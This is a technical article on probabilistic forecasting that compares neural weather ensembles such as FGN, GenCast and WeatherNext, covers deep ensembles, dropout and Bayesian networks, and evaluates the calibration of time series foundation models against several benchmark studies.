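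Some of FGN's maps, especially those of humidity high in the atmosphere, contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the network's internal mesh. Alet and colleagues suspect that these appear because 32 numbers may be slightly too few, which would force nearby points to vary together when they shouldn't. During development, they also had to discard and retrain one network after noticing in the power spectra that some of its rollouts became unstable.

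FourCastNet 3, a model from NVIDIA, includes a term for spatial coherence in its loss. The term breaks each map into waves of different lengths and computes a second CRPS on their strengths. It penalizes shuffling members point by point, because shuffling would change the waves. The noise input consists of random patterns on the sphere with several length and time scales. Fifteen days ahead, the power of the generated maps stayed within about 20% of ERA5's at every wavelength, and forecasts remained sharp for up to 60 days. The power spectrum is only a partial check, since it measures how much a map varies at each scale but not whether the variations are in plausible places.

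### Accuracy, speed and rare events

Alet and colleagues compared FGN with GenCast on the weather of 2023, using 56 forecasts from each and the same reference data for both:

| Measure | Result for FGN |
|---|---|
| CRPS at single locations | better on 99.9% of comparisons, by 6.5% on average |
| Error of the ensemble mean | 5.8% lower on average |
| CRPS of regional maxima | 7.5% better on average |
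| Spread-skill ratio | close to 1 throughout; GenCast's slightly worse for the first 5 to 7 days |
| Cyclone tracks, 3 to 5.5 days ahead | as accurate as GenCast's a day closer to the event |
| Time for one 15-day forecast | just under 1 minute; GenCast needs about 8 |

Part of FGN's advantage on cyclones comes from its six-hour steps, which make it easier for software to follow a storm's center. A version with twelve-hour steps was still more accurate than GenCast from two days ahead. FGN is also much larger, with about 180 million weights in each of its four networks compared with 57 million in GenCast, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The smaller version's results suggest that size and the number of networks explain only part of the lead.

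FGN is faster than GenCast because it runs its network once per forecast step, while GenCast runs its network many times, at least once per refinement. FourCastNet 3 also needs only one pass per step and produces a fifteen-day forecast in about 60 seconds on one graphics processor. Bonev and colleagues report that its accuracy nearly matches GenCast's.

Speed matters most for rare events, because an ensemble misses any event that none of its members contains. If a damaging storm has a probability of 1%, an ensemble of 50 samples from the true distribution will miss it 61% of the time. With 1,000 samples that almost never happens, and the standard error of the estimated probability falls from 1.4 percentage points to 0.3. Generating 1,000 forecasts would take GenCast about 133 hours of processor time, compared with about 17 hours for FGN or FourCastNet 3, though the forecasts can run in parallel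 on many processors. More samples don't help if the model gives the storm the wrong probability.

### Forecasts in daily use

ECMWF has run a neural ensemble, AIFS-CRPS, alongside its physics-based one since 1 July 2025, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026). The "CRPS" in its name refers to its training loss. Google's WeatherNext 2 is an operational version of FGN. Its successor, WeatherNext 3, uses the same approach and issues a new 64-member forecast every hour (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, *WeatherNext 3*, 2026). It takes in recent satellite images as well as estimates of the state of the atmosphere, and predicts conditions near the ground on a finer grid.

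At higher altitudes, WeatherNext 3's CRPS was roughly 5% better than its predecessor's, equivalent to forecasting about six hours further ahead with the same accuracy. Google's researchers also compared it with the second version of ECMWF's neural ensemble on live data from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better on average during the first week of the forecast. The test lasted only six weeks, and the researchers warn against reading much into small differences.

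WeatherNext 3 also shows why a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts. The network learns how wide its ensemble should be from its errors on the training data, which are usually smaller than its errors on new weather. Rasp and colleagues compensate by switching off random parts of the network. During training, both samples for an example use the same reduced network, so differences between reduced networks don't add to the spread that the loss measures. When the model is used to forecast, each ensemble member gets a different reduced network at each step, which makes the ensemble wider than training alone would. For moderate rain, the resulting probabilities matched observed frequencies better than those of WeatherNext 2 or ENS, which were both overconfident. But for the intensity and size of tropical cyclones, WeatherNext 3's ensemble was too narrow, more so than WeatherNext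 2's. The researchers suggest that the larger network may have overfitted the cyclone data.

Van Velthoven and colleagues, working outside Google, tested several of these systems on a harder task: predicting record heat, cold and wind. They took the records for each place and calendar month from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2021, then evaluated forecasts of new records on land in 2022. They compared ENS with four neural ensembles: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast (another network trained on CRPS) and a small version of GenCast. Their main score was a CRPS that counts only the part of the distribution beyond the old record. Two days ahead, all four neural ensembles beat ENS, by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. For wind, three of them were 16% to 19% better than ENS, while the small GenCast was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, the advantage for heat fell to between 2% and 10%.

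A good score for records didn't mean that the models predicted the right number of them. For heat that exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes, Van Velthoven and colleagues divided the average predicted probability by the observed frequency, two days ahead:

| Model | ENS | Small GenCast | U-Cast | WeatherNext 2 | ArchesWeatherGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
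| Predicted / observed | 8.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Only 28 such cases occurred, counting each grid cell and time separately, so the ratios are uncertain, but they help explain the scores. ENS predicted extreme records far too often, and much of the neural models' advantage came from raising fewer false alarms. Even for predictions of heat just above the record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record was broken.

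The results also depended heavily on the choice of reference data. Measured against ERA5, all four neural ensembles had a better overall CRPS for temperature than ENS. Measured against ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather, ArchesWeatherGen's CRPS two days ahead was 58% worse than that of ENS, while WeatherNext 2's was 31% better. WeatherNext 2 starts its forecasts from those operational estimates, and the other three start from ERA5. Some of the reported gains over physics-based forecasts may therefore come from learning the peculiarities of one dataset. Weather stations provide a more independent test. On stations excluded from its training, WeatherNext 3's temperature CRPS was up to 40% better than that of ENS at short range.

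Rainfall in Africa is difficult for all these systems to forecast, because rain gauges are sparse and storms are often smaller than a grid cell. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, compared GraphCast, GenCast and FGN with ENS after applying the same statistical correction to each. Where differences were significant, GraphCast and FGN typically improved on ENS by about 5%. The neural models did better in wet regions, while the physics-based ENS did better in dry, high areas. GraphCast was about as good as FGN overall, though FGN was better at longer range. The comparison doesn't show that generating many futures is unnecessary, because the correction used only each ensemble's mean and rebuilt the distribution from past errors, discarding any information in the ensembles' spread.

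The raw ensembles can still be improved. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) adjusted AIFS-CRPS and a physics-based ensemble to match observations at individual sites. The adjustment improved both at all forecast ranges and by similar amounts, even though AIFS-CRPS was trained on a score that rewards calibration.

### Other time series

The same methods work for sales, electricity and traffic, where a forecast contains far fewer values. Sundial, a time series foundation model, uses a transformer to summarize the past and a small flow-matching network to turn noise into the next stretch of the series. It can generate any number of possible futures without assuming a particular probability curve or set of bins.

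Engression is closer to FGN. It adds random noise to a network's inputs and trains on a score that compares generated samples with the outcome and with each other. EngressionTS, software by Tomar and colleagues, applies this method to existing forecasting networks. It scales the history to a standard range. For training, it makes two copies, adds a different random number between −1 and 1 to each value, and runs the network on both. The loss is the energy score, computed from two samples as in FGN. To forecast, the program runs the network on 100 noisy copies of the history, producing 100 possible futures.

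One study tested 11 networks on solar power, electricity use and road traffic, predicting 24 hours ahead. It compared engression with a Gaussian head, a set of nine quantiles and two methods that correct intervals after training, on each network. Engression had the best CRPS for seven of the 11 networks on solar power, eight on electricity and five on traffic.

Its intervals were much less reliable. On electricity use, its 95% intervals covered 63% of outcomes for the median network, compared with 92% for the Gaussian head. Three of the networks show how little the CRPS can reveal about this:

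| Network, on electricity use | CRPS, Gaussian | CRPS, engression | Coverage, Gaussian | Coverage, engression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMixer | 0.045 | 0.025 | 95% | 49% |
| TiDE | 0.222 | 0.028 | 99% | 67% |
| GRU | 0.348 | 0.077 | 57% | 90% |

With TSMixer, a network built from simple layers that mix information across time and across series, engression cut the CRPS by almost half, but its 95% intervals contained only 49% of the outcomes. That coverage is far too low, although Tomar and colleagues describe the narrow intervals as a good balance between sharpness and coverage. Using only 100 samples can't account for a gap this large. Overfitting might explain it, for the reason Rasp and colleagues give for their weather model. Tomar and colleagues tested each dataset on only seven days and used default settings for all the networks, so careful tuning might improve the coverage. With the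 GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, engression was better on both measures, so the noise input doesn't always make the intervals too narrow.

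## What do ensembles and dropout reveal that one model does not?

One trained network gives one predictive distribution, which doesn't show how different the forecast might have been if training had started from other random weights. Comparing several separately trained copies of the network can show this. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends training five copies on the full dataset, varying only the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Older ensemble methods train each member on a random sample drawn with replacement, which includes only about 63% of the distinct examples, and this made the results worse.

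Where the data determine the answer, the members should agree. Where the data leave it open, they may settle on different answers.

### Five networks at the fork

Suppose five networks trained on squared error predict where a vehicle will go at the fork, where half of all vehicles end up at +1 and half at −1. The best single prediction is 0, so with enough data all five networks predict 0. Their predictions have zero variance even though the outcomes have a variance of 1, the largest possible for positions between −1 and +1. The networks' agreement is therefore not evidence that the vehicle will end up near 0, where no vehicle goes.

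Disagreement between point predictions measures uncertainty about the model, which here means uncertainty about the average outcome. It doesn't measure how far outcomes vary around that average. More training data makes the five networks agree more closely but doesn't make the next vehicle easier to predict.

People nevertheless often use this disagreement as an error bar. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this with five networks trained with squared error to predict the release years of songs. Intervals meant to contain 80% of the outcomes contained 20%. If the errors are normally distributed, the spread between the networks was about a fifth of what it should have been.

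### Adding up two kinds of variance

The remedy is to have each member *m* predict a mean μ<sub>m</sub> and a variance σ<sub>m</sub>², using an output head like those described earlier. The ensemble's forecast is then an equal mixture of *M* curves. To draw from it, one picks a member at random and draws from that member's curve. The average of *Y*² over such draws is the average of σ<sub>m</sub>² + μ<sub>m</sub>². Subtracting the square of the overall mean, μ*, gives the variance:

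Var(*Y*) = (1/*M*) Σ<sub>m</sub> σ<sub>m</sub>² + (1/*M*) Σ<sub>m</sub> (μ<sub>m</sub> − μ*)².

Researchers usually read the first term, the average of the members' predicted variances, as aleatoric uncertainty, and the second, the variance of their predicted means, as epistemic uncertainty. At the fork, each member now predicts a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the total variance is 1 rather than 0. The forecast is still a single bell curve centered on the verge, because averaging five identical curves doesn't change their shape.

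Here are the forecasts of three networks for the sandwich shop, which has many records of Tuesdays and none of Sundays. Each network's forecast appears as its mean, then its standard deviation:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average variance | Variance of means | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 38, 20 | 39, 21 | 40, 22 | 442 | 0.7 | 21.0 |
| Sunday | 20, 10 | 35, 11 | 65, 13 | 130 | 350 | 21.9 |

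The total standard deviations are almost the same, but disagreement between the networks accounts for 0.2% of the variance on Tuesday and 73% on Sunday. Any one of these networks alone would have given a Sunday standard deviation of 13 or less.

When an ensemble forecasts several steps ahead, the same network must generate each simulated path from start to finish. Suppose three networks predict average daily demand of 90, 100 and 110 throughout next week. If each path stays with one network, their disagreement gives the weekly total a standard deviation of 57. If the program picks a network at random each day, the differences partly cancel and the standard deviation drops to 22. The larger figure is right because a network that is wrong about Monday is likely to be wrong in the same direction on Tuesday.

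### Dropout and the Bayesian reading

Dropout is a training technique that sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero at each update, which makes it harder for a network to memorize its data. Programs normally switch it off for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on and run the same input through the network many times, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. Each pass drops different units, so the passes act as an ensemble that needs only one training run. The predictive variance is the variance across passes plus a noise term that is the same for every input. If the user leaves out the noise term, dropout fails at the fork as the five networks do, because every pass gives a value near 0.

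The theory behind it comes from Bayesian neural networks, which assign probabilities to all possible settings of the weights *w*. Given training data *D*, the forecast is an average over those settings:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) *p*(*w* | *D*) d*w*.

The distribution *p*(*w* | *D*), called the posterior, is too complicated to compute for a large network. One common approximation, Bayes by Backprop, gives every weight its own bell curve and learns the means and standard deviations by optimizing the same kind of bound used to train latent variable models. This doubles the number of parameters. Gal and Ghahramani show that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, also approximately fits a distribution over weights, in which the weights leaving a unit are either all at their learned values or all zero.

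Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt this reading when the dropout rate is fixed in advance, since a posterior has to depend on the data. Suppose a network has a single weight, the true relationship is *y* = *wx* without noise, and dropout removes the input 10% of the time. Training on squared error finds the weight *w*, so a pass returns *wx* with a probability of 90% and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation across passes is 0.3*wx*, whether the network learned from ten examples or ten million, while a posterior would have narrowed to a point. In a large network, many units contribute to the output and the spread is smaller, but it still depends on the chosen rate. A later variant, concrete dropout, learns the rates during training.

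Deep ensembles can also be interpreted as Bayesian. When training penalizes large weights, the loss equals the negative logarithm of the posterior plus a constant, so each member ends up near a local peak of the posterior. Averaging the members' predictions then roughly approximates the integral over the posterior. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) summarizes the dispute over this interpretation. Critics point out that adding members never makes the ensemble converge to the true posterior, because every member sits near a peak. But methods with that guarantee haven't beaten plain ensembles, and bell-curve approximations have usually done worse.

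Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their ensemble method non-Bayesian and see that as an advantage. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true and shifts weight to it as data accumulate. An ensemble keeps combining its members, which can help when none of them is true.

### Can the two terms be trusted separately?

The variance of the means has one exact interpretation. For any outcome *y*,

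(1/*M*) Σ<sub>m</sub> (μ<sub>m</sub> − *y*)² = (μ* − *y*)² + (1/*M*) Σ<sub>m</sub> (μ<sub>m</sub> − μ*)².

If the shop sells 45 sandwiches on its first Sunday, the three networks have squared errors of 625, 100 and 400, which average 375. The ensemble mean, 40, has a squared error of 25. The difference, 350, is the members' disagreement. Averaging the predictions always improves on the members' average squared error by exactly this disagreement. But the remaining error, (μ* − *y*)², can be any size, and the disagreement doesn't reveal a mistake that all the members share.

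In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026), ten networks predicted how far a car's bumper beam moves during a simulated crash, given the thickness of its two steel parts. The simulator's data contained no measurement noise, so nearly all of the error came from the networks. A band of two standard deviations on either side of their average prediction should contain about 95% of the true values, but it contained 42%. In two of the five test crashes, nine of the networks agreed to within a few millimeters and shared a bias, and the band contained only 5% and 6% of the true values. In the other three, it contained about two thirds, mainly because the tenth network had trained badly and its predictions widened the band.

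A single network with concrete dropout had bands nearly twice as wide, and they contained every true value. Its average error was also larger, 4.5% compared with 2.9%. Five crashes are too few to establish that its uncertainty was well calibrated. Its widest band was for the crash it predicted worst, but its narrowest was for the crash it predicted third worst.

The average variance is a good measure of noise only if the individual members are well calibrated, and even then the combined forecast may be poorly calibrated. Suppose each member chooses among several outcomes, gives its top choice a probability of 70%, and is right 70% of the time. The ensemble's top choice may be right 75% of the time, but its probability can't exceed 70%, the average of the members' top probabilities, so the ensemble would then be underconfident. McAfee and Barnes observed this in short-range climate forecasts,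 where the ensemble was more accurate than its best member but had a worse logarithmic score.

### Two comparisons on time series

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) tested a kind of ensemble that needs fewer parameters than a set of separate models. In BatchEnsemble, all members share one weight matrix per layer. Each member has its own multiplier for each of the layer's inputs and outputs, and its own constant to add to each output. In a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the members share 10,000 weights, and each member has 300 parameters of its own.

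They built this into a GRU and compared it with a deep ensemble, dropout and a single network. The ensembles had ten members, and every network predicted a mean and a variance. The datasets were monthly US electricity production from 1985 to 2018 and ten years of daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne. The networks predicted five steps from the previous twelve, using 2,000 sampled paths, and were tested on the last fifth of each series.

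BatchEnsemble had the smallest prediction error and the best logarithmic score on both series, with the deep ensemble close behind on error. The deep ensemble was the best calibrated on temperature. Dropout had the worst logarithmic score on electricity, but beat the single network on temperature. The single network's uncertainty was misleading on temperature, because forecasts with lower predicted uncertainty tended to have larger errors. With the other three methods, errors generally grew with the predicted uncertainty. The electricity test covers only about 80 months, so the exact order of the methods could easily change with another series.

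*Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (Toure, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison with a different ranking. They forecast 96 steps ahead on seven datasets, including electricity use, weather, generator vibration and muscle signals. Their own model is a Bayesian neural network that writes each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and learns a normal distribution for each entry in them. For a layer of 256 by 256 weights and thin matrices 16 columns wide, it stores 16,384 numbers, compared with 131,072 for Bayes by Backprop.

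All the systems combined pretrained networks with a head that predicts a mean and a variance. The table shows results for 90% intervals, averaged over the datasets. The deviation is the average absolute difference between each dataset's coverage and 90%, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

| Method | Squared error | Coverage | Deviation, in points | Interval width | Parameters, in millions |
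|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin-matrix Bayesian | 0.390 | 90.5% | 3.15 | 1.77 | 1.8 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.443 | 92.3% | 3.32 | 2.10 | 9.7 |
| Dropout | 0.389 | 87.8% | 4.89 | 1.65 | 4.9 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.396 | 84.6% | 6.07 | 1.52 | 24.3 |
| Single network | 0.406 | 82.6% | not given | 1.48 | 4.9 |

An earlier version of the same systems shows how much the predicted variance matters. Its heads were trained on squared error, so its intervals reflected only the disagreement among ensemble members or dropout samples. The 90% intervals contained 25% of outcomes for the deep ensemble and 33% for dropout.

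The thin-matrix model reached 81% coverage even without a predicted variance, but its intervals were more than six times as wide as the ensemble's and its squared error was higher. The width probably reflects how much the training settings let the weights vary. Toure and colleagues tuned those settings with calibration in mind, which may partly explain the model's lead in coverage. Its logarithmic score was nearly the same as dropout's (0.814 versus 0.817).

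### Why the rankings differ

In the seven-dataset test, the deep ensemble's coverage was only two points higher than the single network's. Disagreement between the ensemble's networks therefore added little, and most of the shortfall must come from predicted variances that were too small, which averaging can't correct. Dropout may have done better because its network trains with some units missing. This makes its training errors larger, so it learns to predict larger variances. In the crash test, the networks didn't predict a variance, so the ensemble's intervals depended entirely on disagreement between networks that had learned nearly the same function.

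Some early evidence for ensembles has a similar complication. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared an ensemble that learned its variances with published dropout results that used a fixed noise term. On a dataset of building energy needs, the logarithmic score was 1.99 for dropout and 1.38 for the ensemble, where lower is better. A single network with a learned variance scored 1.61, so more than half of the improvement didn't require an ensemble.

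The dropout rate also differed between studies. Blørstad and colleagues fixed it at 10% in small networks, while Chavare's network learned 25 separate rates. Toure and colleagues selected four pretrained networks separately for each of the two Bayesian models, for dropout and for the deep ensemble, but reused the thin-matrix model's selection for the single network. Their table therefore ranks whole systems, not uncertainty methods alone. Besher and colleagues found that no approach to uncertainty was best in every setting they tested.

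BatchEnsemble has also had mixed results. Blørstad and colleagues cite a 2026 study of image classification in which it did clearly worse than deep ensembles. They suggest that the way image networks reuse weights makes it hard for ensemble members to differ, but acknowledge this doesn't explain all of the image results.

### Data unlike the training data

The benefit of averaging equals the disagreement among members, so ensembles should help most where members disagree most, which is often on unfamiliar inputs. McAfee and Barnes tested this on El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. They trained three ensembles of 100 networks on climate simulations up to 1949, 2024 and 2098 respectively. Each network used three months of ocean and wind maps to predict which of four ranges an El Niño index would fall into for each of the next 24 months.

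As the simulated climate warmed, the predictions got worse. Disagreement among ensemble members also rose from about 2040, most of all in the two ensembles that hadn't trained on the later years. The ensembles lost accuracy more slowly than their average members. But for forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the average uncertainty of the individual members fell slightly, so a user who relied on that average alone would have become more confident as the forecasts got worse.

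Disagreement works better as a warning than as an estimate of the error. Blørstad and colleagues trained networks on Californian house prices after removing districts with extreme values of two important features, then included those districts in the test. If a forecast's variances are right, their average should be close to the mean squared error:

| Method | Average variance | Variance of means | Mean squared error, approximate |
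|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.386 | 0.03 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.03 |
| Dropout | 0.050 | 0.176 | 0.29 |
| Single network | 0.044 | 0 | 0.29 |

The ensembles were far more accurate than the single network. The deep ensemble's total variance was too large, at about 13 times its squared error, while the single network's variance was about a seventh of what it should have been. A few extreme districts may dominate these averages. On ordinary test data, all the methods produced intervals that were too wide. The single network was the best calibrated there, because disagreement between ensemble members widened the intervals further.

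The response to unfamiliar data also varies from one network to another. Toure and colleagues measured how much their Bayesian networks' internal representations varied when they redrew the weights. For a network trained on transformer temperatures, this variation was 6 times its normal level on one set of torque measurements, 35 times on a less similar set, and 408 times on electricity use, the least similar of all. For a network trained on sound recordings, it was about 3 times the normal level on all three datasets. On recordings of human motion, that network's variation was lower than on sound.

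Some changes do not show up in the inputs. If the coach company drops the sandwich shop from its route without notice, the sales history will still look normal on the first day without coaches. The networks will all agree on the old forecast, which will be wrong.

### The cost

A deep ensemble of five networks takes five times the training and storage of one. Chavare's ten networks took about ten hours to train on a fast processor, while the dropout network took 2.6 hours on a slower one. Dropout moves the extra computation to prediction, which took 50 passes per forecast in that test. An ensemble that samples paths can divide them among its members, as FGN does with its four networks, so generating a forecast need not take longer than with one network.

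The benefit of each extra network shrinks quickly. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reduced the classification error from 22.2% to 19.1% with five networks, but only to 18.7% with ten. In the El Niño forecasts, the improvement leveled off at 10 to 20 networks. A small ensemble gives a rough measure of disagreement. If the means of five members follow a bell curve, the standard error of their estimated variance is about 70% of the true variance.

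BatchEnsemble mainly saves memory, since the program still has to calculate every member's output. For the electricity and temperature series, it needed 10,790 parameters, compared with 5,538 for the dropout network and 55,380 for the deep ensemble. Another way to save resources is to train one network to imitate a finished ensemble, but McAfee and Barnes note that such networks have struggled to reproduce the rise in disagreement between members on unfamiliar data.

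## How well calibrated are current forecasting models?

Time series foundation models are a hard test of calibration because people apply them to series outside their training data. Two large studies compared these models' predicted quantiles with real outcomes. Adler and colleagues concluded that the models are well calibrated, while *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* describes miscalibration as "widespread".

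### Five good results and a bad one

Adler and colleagues tested Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0, TimesFM, TiRex and YingLong on six datasets, predicting 64 steps ahead. For comparison, they fitted ARIMA and N-BEATS, an older neural forecaster, to the earlier part of each dataset. The table shows their probabilistic calibration errors, the average gaps between quantile levels and observed frequencies:

| Dataset | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
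|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Shop sales, daily | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 0.031–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate, every second | 0.048–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| Crime reports, daily | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Patent filings, monthly | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

Adler and colleagues treat calibration errors below about 0.05 as good, which is a fairly generous standard. Bell-shaped forecasts with the right centers but standard deviations 27% too small would have an error of 0.05, and their 80% intervals would contain only 65% of outcomes.

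The foundation models' intervals, however, were not consistently too narrow. Excluding patents, the average coverage of their 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals was within about five points of the ideal average of 50% in 22 of the 25 combinations of model and dataset. YingLong's coverage on heart rate was the furthest off, at 39.5%. Prior exposure to the data doesn't seem to explain the good results, since Moirai 2.0 and YingLong had trained on the shop sales data but had the highest errors of the five models on it.

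On patents, every model was overconfident. Some deterioration is unsurprising, because a 64-step forecast covers about a minute of heart rate but more than five years of patent filings. Average coverage for the foundation models ranged from 30% for YingLong to 47% for Chronos-Bolt. Chronos-Bolt's coverage was close to the ideal 50%, yet its calibration error was 0.176. Forecasts with a persistent bias would produce this combination, and widening their intervals would not correct the bias. For example, if bell curves have the right spread but are all centered 0.55 standard deviations too low, average coverage is still 45% but the calibration error is about 0.165.

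The comparison with ARIMA is less convincing than it looks in the table. Adler and colleagues also ran the models on normally distributed random noise, which ARIMA should be able to describe almost perfectly. Its intervals were about twice as wide as the spread of the noise, and they contained 74% of outcomes on average instead of 50%. Doubling the width of a perfect forecast's intervals would give 75%, so the error may come from how the software computed the intervals rather than from ARIMA itself. On the simulated series in *Foundation or Formula?*, an automatic ARIMA's 80% intervals were slightly too narrow.

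### Changing the output head

The five models differ in architecture and training data, so comparing them doesn't show how much the output head matters. Adler and colleagues isolated the head's effect by keeping each pretrained network fixed and training new heads on its internal summaries of the past. They trained a Gaussian head, a Student-t head, a mixture of four different distributions, and a new quantile head as a control, using a large, varied collection of data that didn't include the six test datasets. The new quantile heads forecast as well as the originals, so the training procedure didn't visibly worsen the forecasts.

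The quantile, Student-t and mixture heads had nearly the same calibration error on every dataset. Two other mixtures, one of five Gaussians and one of five Student-t distributions, did about as well. The single Gaussian was consistently underconfident and usually the worst calibrated.

Adler and colleagues suggest that a single bell curve is not flexible enough. This can cause underconfidence when outcomes have heavy tails. Suppose outcomes follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The best Gaussian under the logarithmic score has the same mean and variance, so rare extremes widen the whole curve. Its 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals contain 31%, 57%, 76% and 89% of outcomes. The same forecast is overconfident in the far tails, with 2.1% of outcomes outside its 99% interval instead of 1%. Adler and colleagues looked only at levels between 10% and 90%, which would reveal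 the underconfidence but miss the overconfidence in the far tails.

### Larger errors on 55 datasets

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* covers 14 models and 55 dataset configurations from the GIFT-Eval benchmark, each a dataset at one sampling frequency. The table shows selected results averaged over the configurations, first with all future steps pooled and then with each step judged separately.

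| Model | How it represents the distribution | Pooled error | Horizon-wise error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | Mixture of curves | 0.048 | 0.078 |
| TiRex | Quantiles | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | Quantiles | 0.051 | 0.080 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | 0.064 | 0.092 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Quantiles | 0.074 | 0.101 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | Bins | 0.102 | 0.124 |
| Sundial | Samples from flow matching | 0.147 | 0.168 |

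Across all models and datasets, the horizon-wise error was 40% larger on average. Part of that increase is noise, but the difference was larger than chance would explain in 82% of the model and dataset combinations where the study could test it.

Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. If its forecasts were bell-shaped and correctly centered, this would mean the intervals were 59% too narrow. Using 500 sampled futures instead of 100 barely changed Sundial's errors, so they don't come from drawing too few samples.

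*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, a separate benchmark by Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, supports this result. It tested six models on vehicle counts at a Romanian road junction, Poland's electricity load and the price of a fund that tracks the US stock market. Sundial's 80% intervals contained about 35% of outcomes on electricity and less than 30% on the fund. On electricity, TiRex's coverage stayed within four percentage points of 80%. The electricity and junction data are recent enough to lie outside the models' known training data, so TiRex's good calibration there probably did not come from memorizing the series.

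### How far the two verdicts really differ

Chronos-Bolt-Base and TiRex appear in both large studies. TiRex has a pooled error of 0.050 on the 55 configurations and an average error of 0.056 over Adler and colleagues' six datasets. For Chronos-Bolt-Base, the figures are 0.051 and 0.058. The two studies' results are therefore close, although only one study describes the models as well calibrated.

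Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the patents data. Without it, the average errors in Adler and colleagues' study fall to 0.029 for TiRex and 0.034 for Chronos-Bolt-Base. They present patents as a difficult exception, but a larger collection of data contains more such exceptions. The standard error of TiRex's average across the 55 configurations is 0.007, which implies that the standard deviation of its error across them is about 0.05, as large as the average. A user with a new series can't tell from the average whether the model will behave as it does on online reviews or as it does on patents.

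The choice of models also matters. Adler and colleagues tested only models that predict quantiles. Of the 14 models in the larger study, 11 have pooled errors between 0.048 and 0.075, and the three outside that range are Sundial and two versions of Chronos-T5. Adler and colleagues suggest that foundation models avoid the overconfidence common in image and text models because they train on a quantile loss, which rewards calibration. This can't be the whole explanation, because the older Moirai models in the larger study train on the likelihood of a mixture and are as well calibrated as the best quantile models. Chronos-T5 trains on cross-entropy, which is also a proper score, but is much less well calibrated. It also generates its forecasts one sampled step at a time, so small errors can accumulate, but nobody has isolated the cause of its poor calibration.

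Accuracy is not a reliable guide to calibration either. *t<sub>0</sub>* (2026), which introduces a newer foundation model, compares 18 models on all of GIFT-Eval. Chronos-2 has a slightly better CRPS than TiRex (0.485 compared with 0.489), although its pooled calibration error in the larger study is higher. Sundial has the worst CRPS of the 18, although its median forecasts are more accurate than those of two other models. Narrow intervals around reasonable medians would produce that combination.

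The averaging method can also change how well calibrated a model appears. When *t<sub>0</sub>* pools every forecast step in GIFT-Eval, the smaller version of its model looks very well calibrated. Its 80% intervals contain 78.4% of outcomes, and coverage is within 1.4 points of the stated level at all 11 quantile levels tested. These results aren't comparable with the larger study's pooled error of 0.050 for TiRex, because that study takes absolute errors within each dataset before averaging. Pooling the whole benchmark lets quantiles that are too high on one dataset offset quantiles that are too low on another.

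The same model shows why good results between the 10% and 90% quantiles are weak evidence of accuracy on rare events. Its released software has no quantiles outside that range, so a user who asks for the 1% quantile receives the 10% quantile. On GIFT-Eval, 10.9% of outcomes fell below that supposed 1% quantile. A shop that ordered enough stock to meet the supposed 99% quantile of demand would actually be using the 90% quantile, and would run short about one time in ten.

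### High forecasts and low forecasts

Even within one dataset, a small pooled error can hide large errors. For hourly air pollution, the smallest Moirai model in the larger study has a pooled error of 0.015. But 27% of outcomes fall below its 10% quantile when it predicts pollution peaks, and about 2% do when it predicts its lowest values. Someone who relied on the pooled error would underestimate how often pollution falls well below a predicted peak.

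For traffic speeds in Seattle, the errors at the top of the distribution are in the opposite direction. When the small version of Chronos-T5 predicts congestion, 29% of actual speeds exceed its 90% quantile, compared with the intended 10% and about 4% when it predicts fast traffic. A navigation service that relied on these forecasts would too often treat congestion as certain.

In both cases the forecasts are too extreme, and the study found the same pattern with other models on electricity use and economic series. Random estimation errors alone can cause this. Suppose a shop's expected demand varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10, and actual demand varies around that expectation with the same standard deviation. A model estimates each day's expected demand with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 5. If it predicts bell curves with a standard deviation of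 11.2, which allows for both its own errors and the variation around expected demand, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall.

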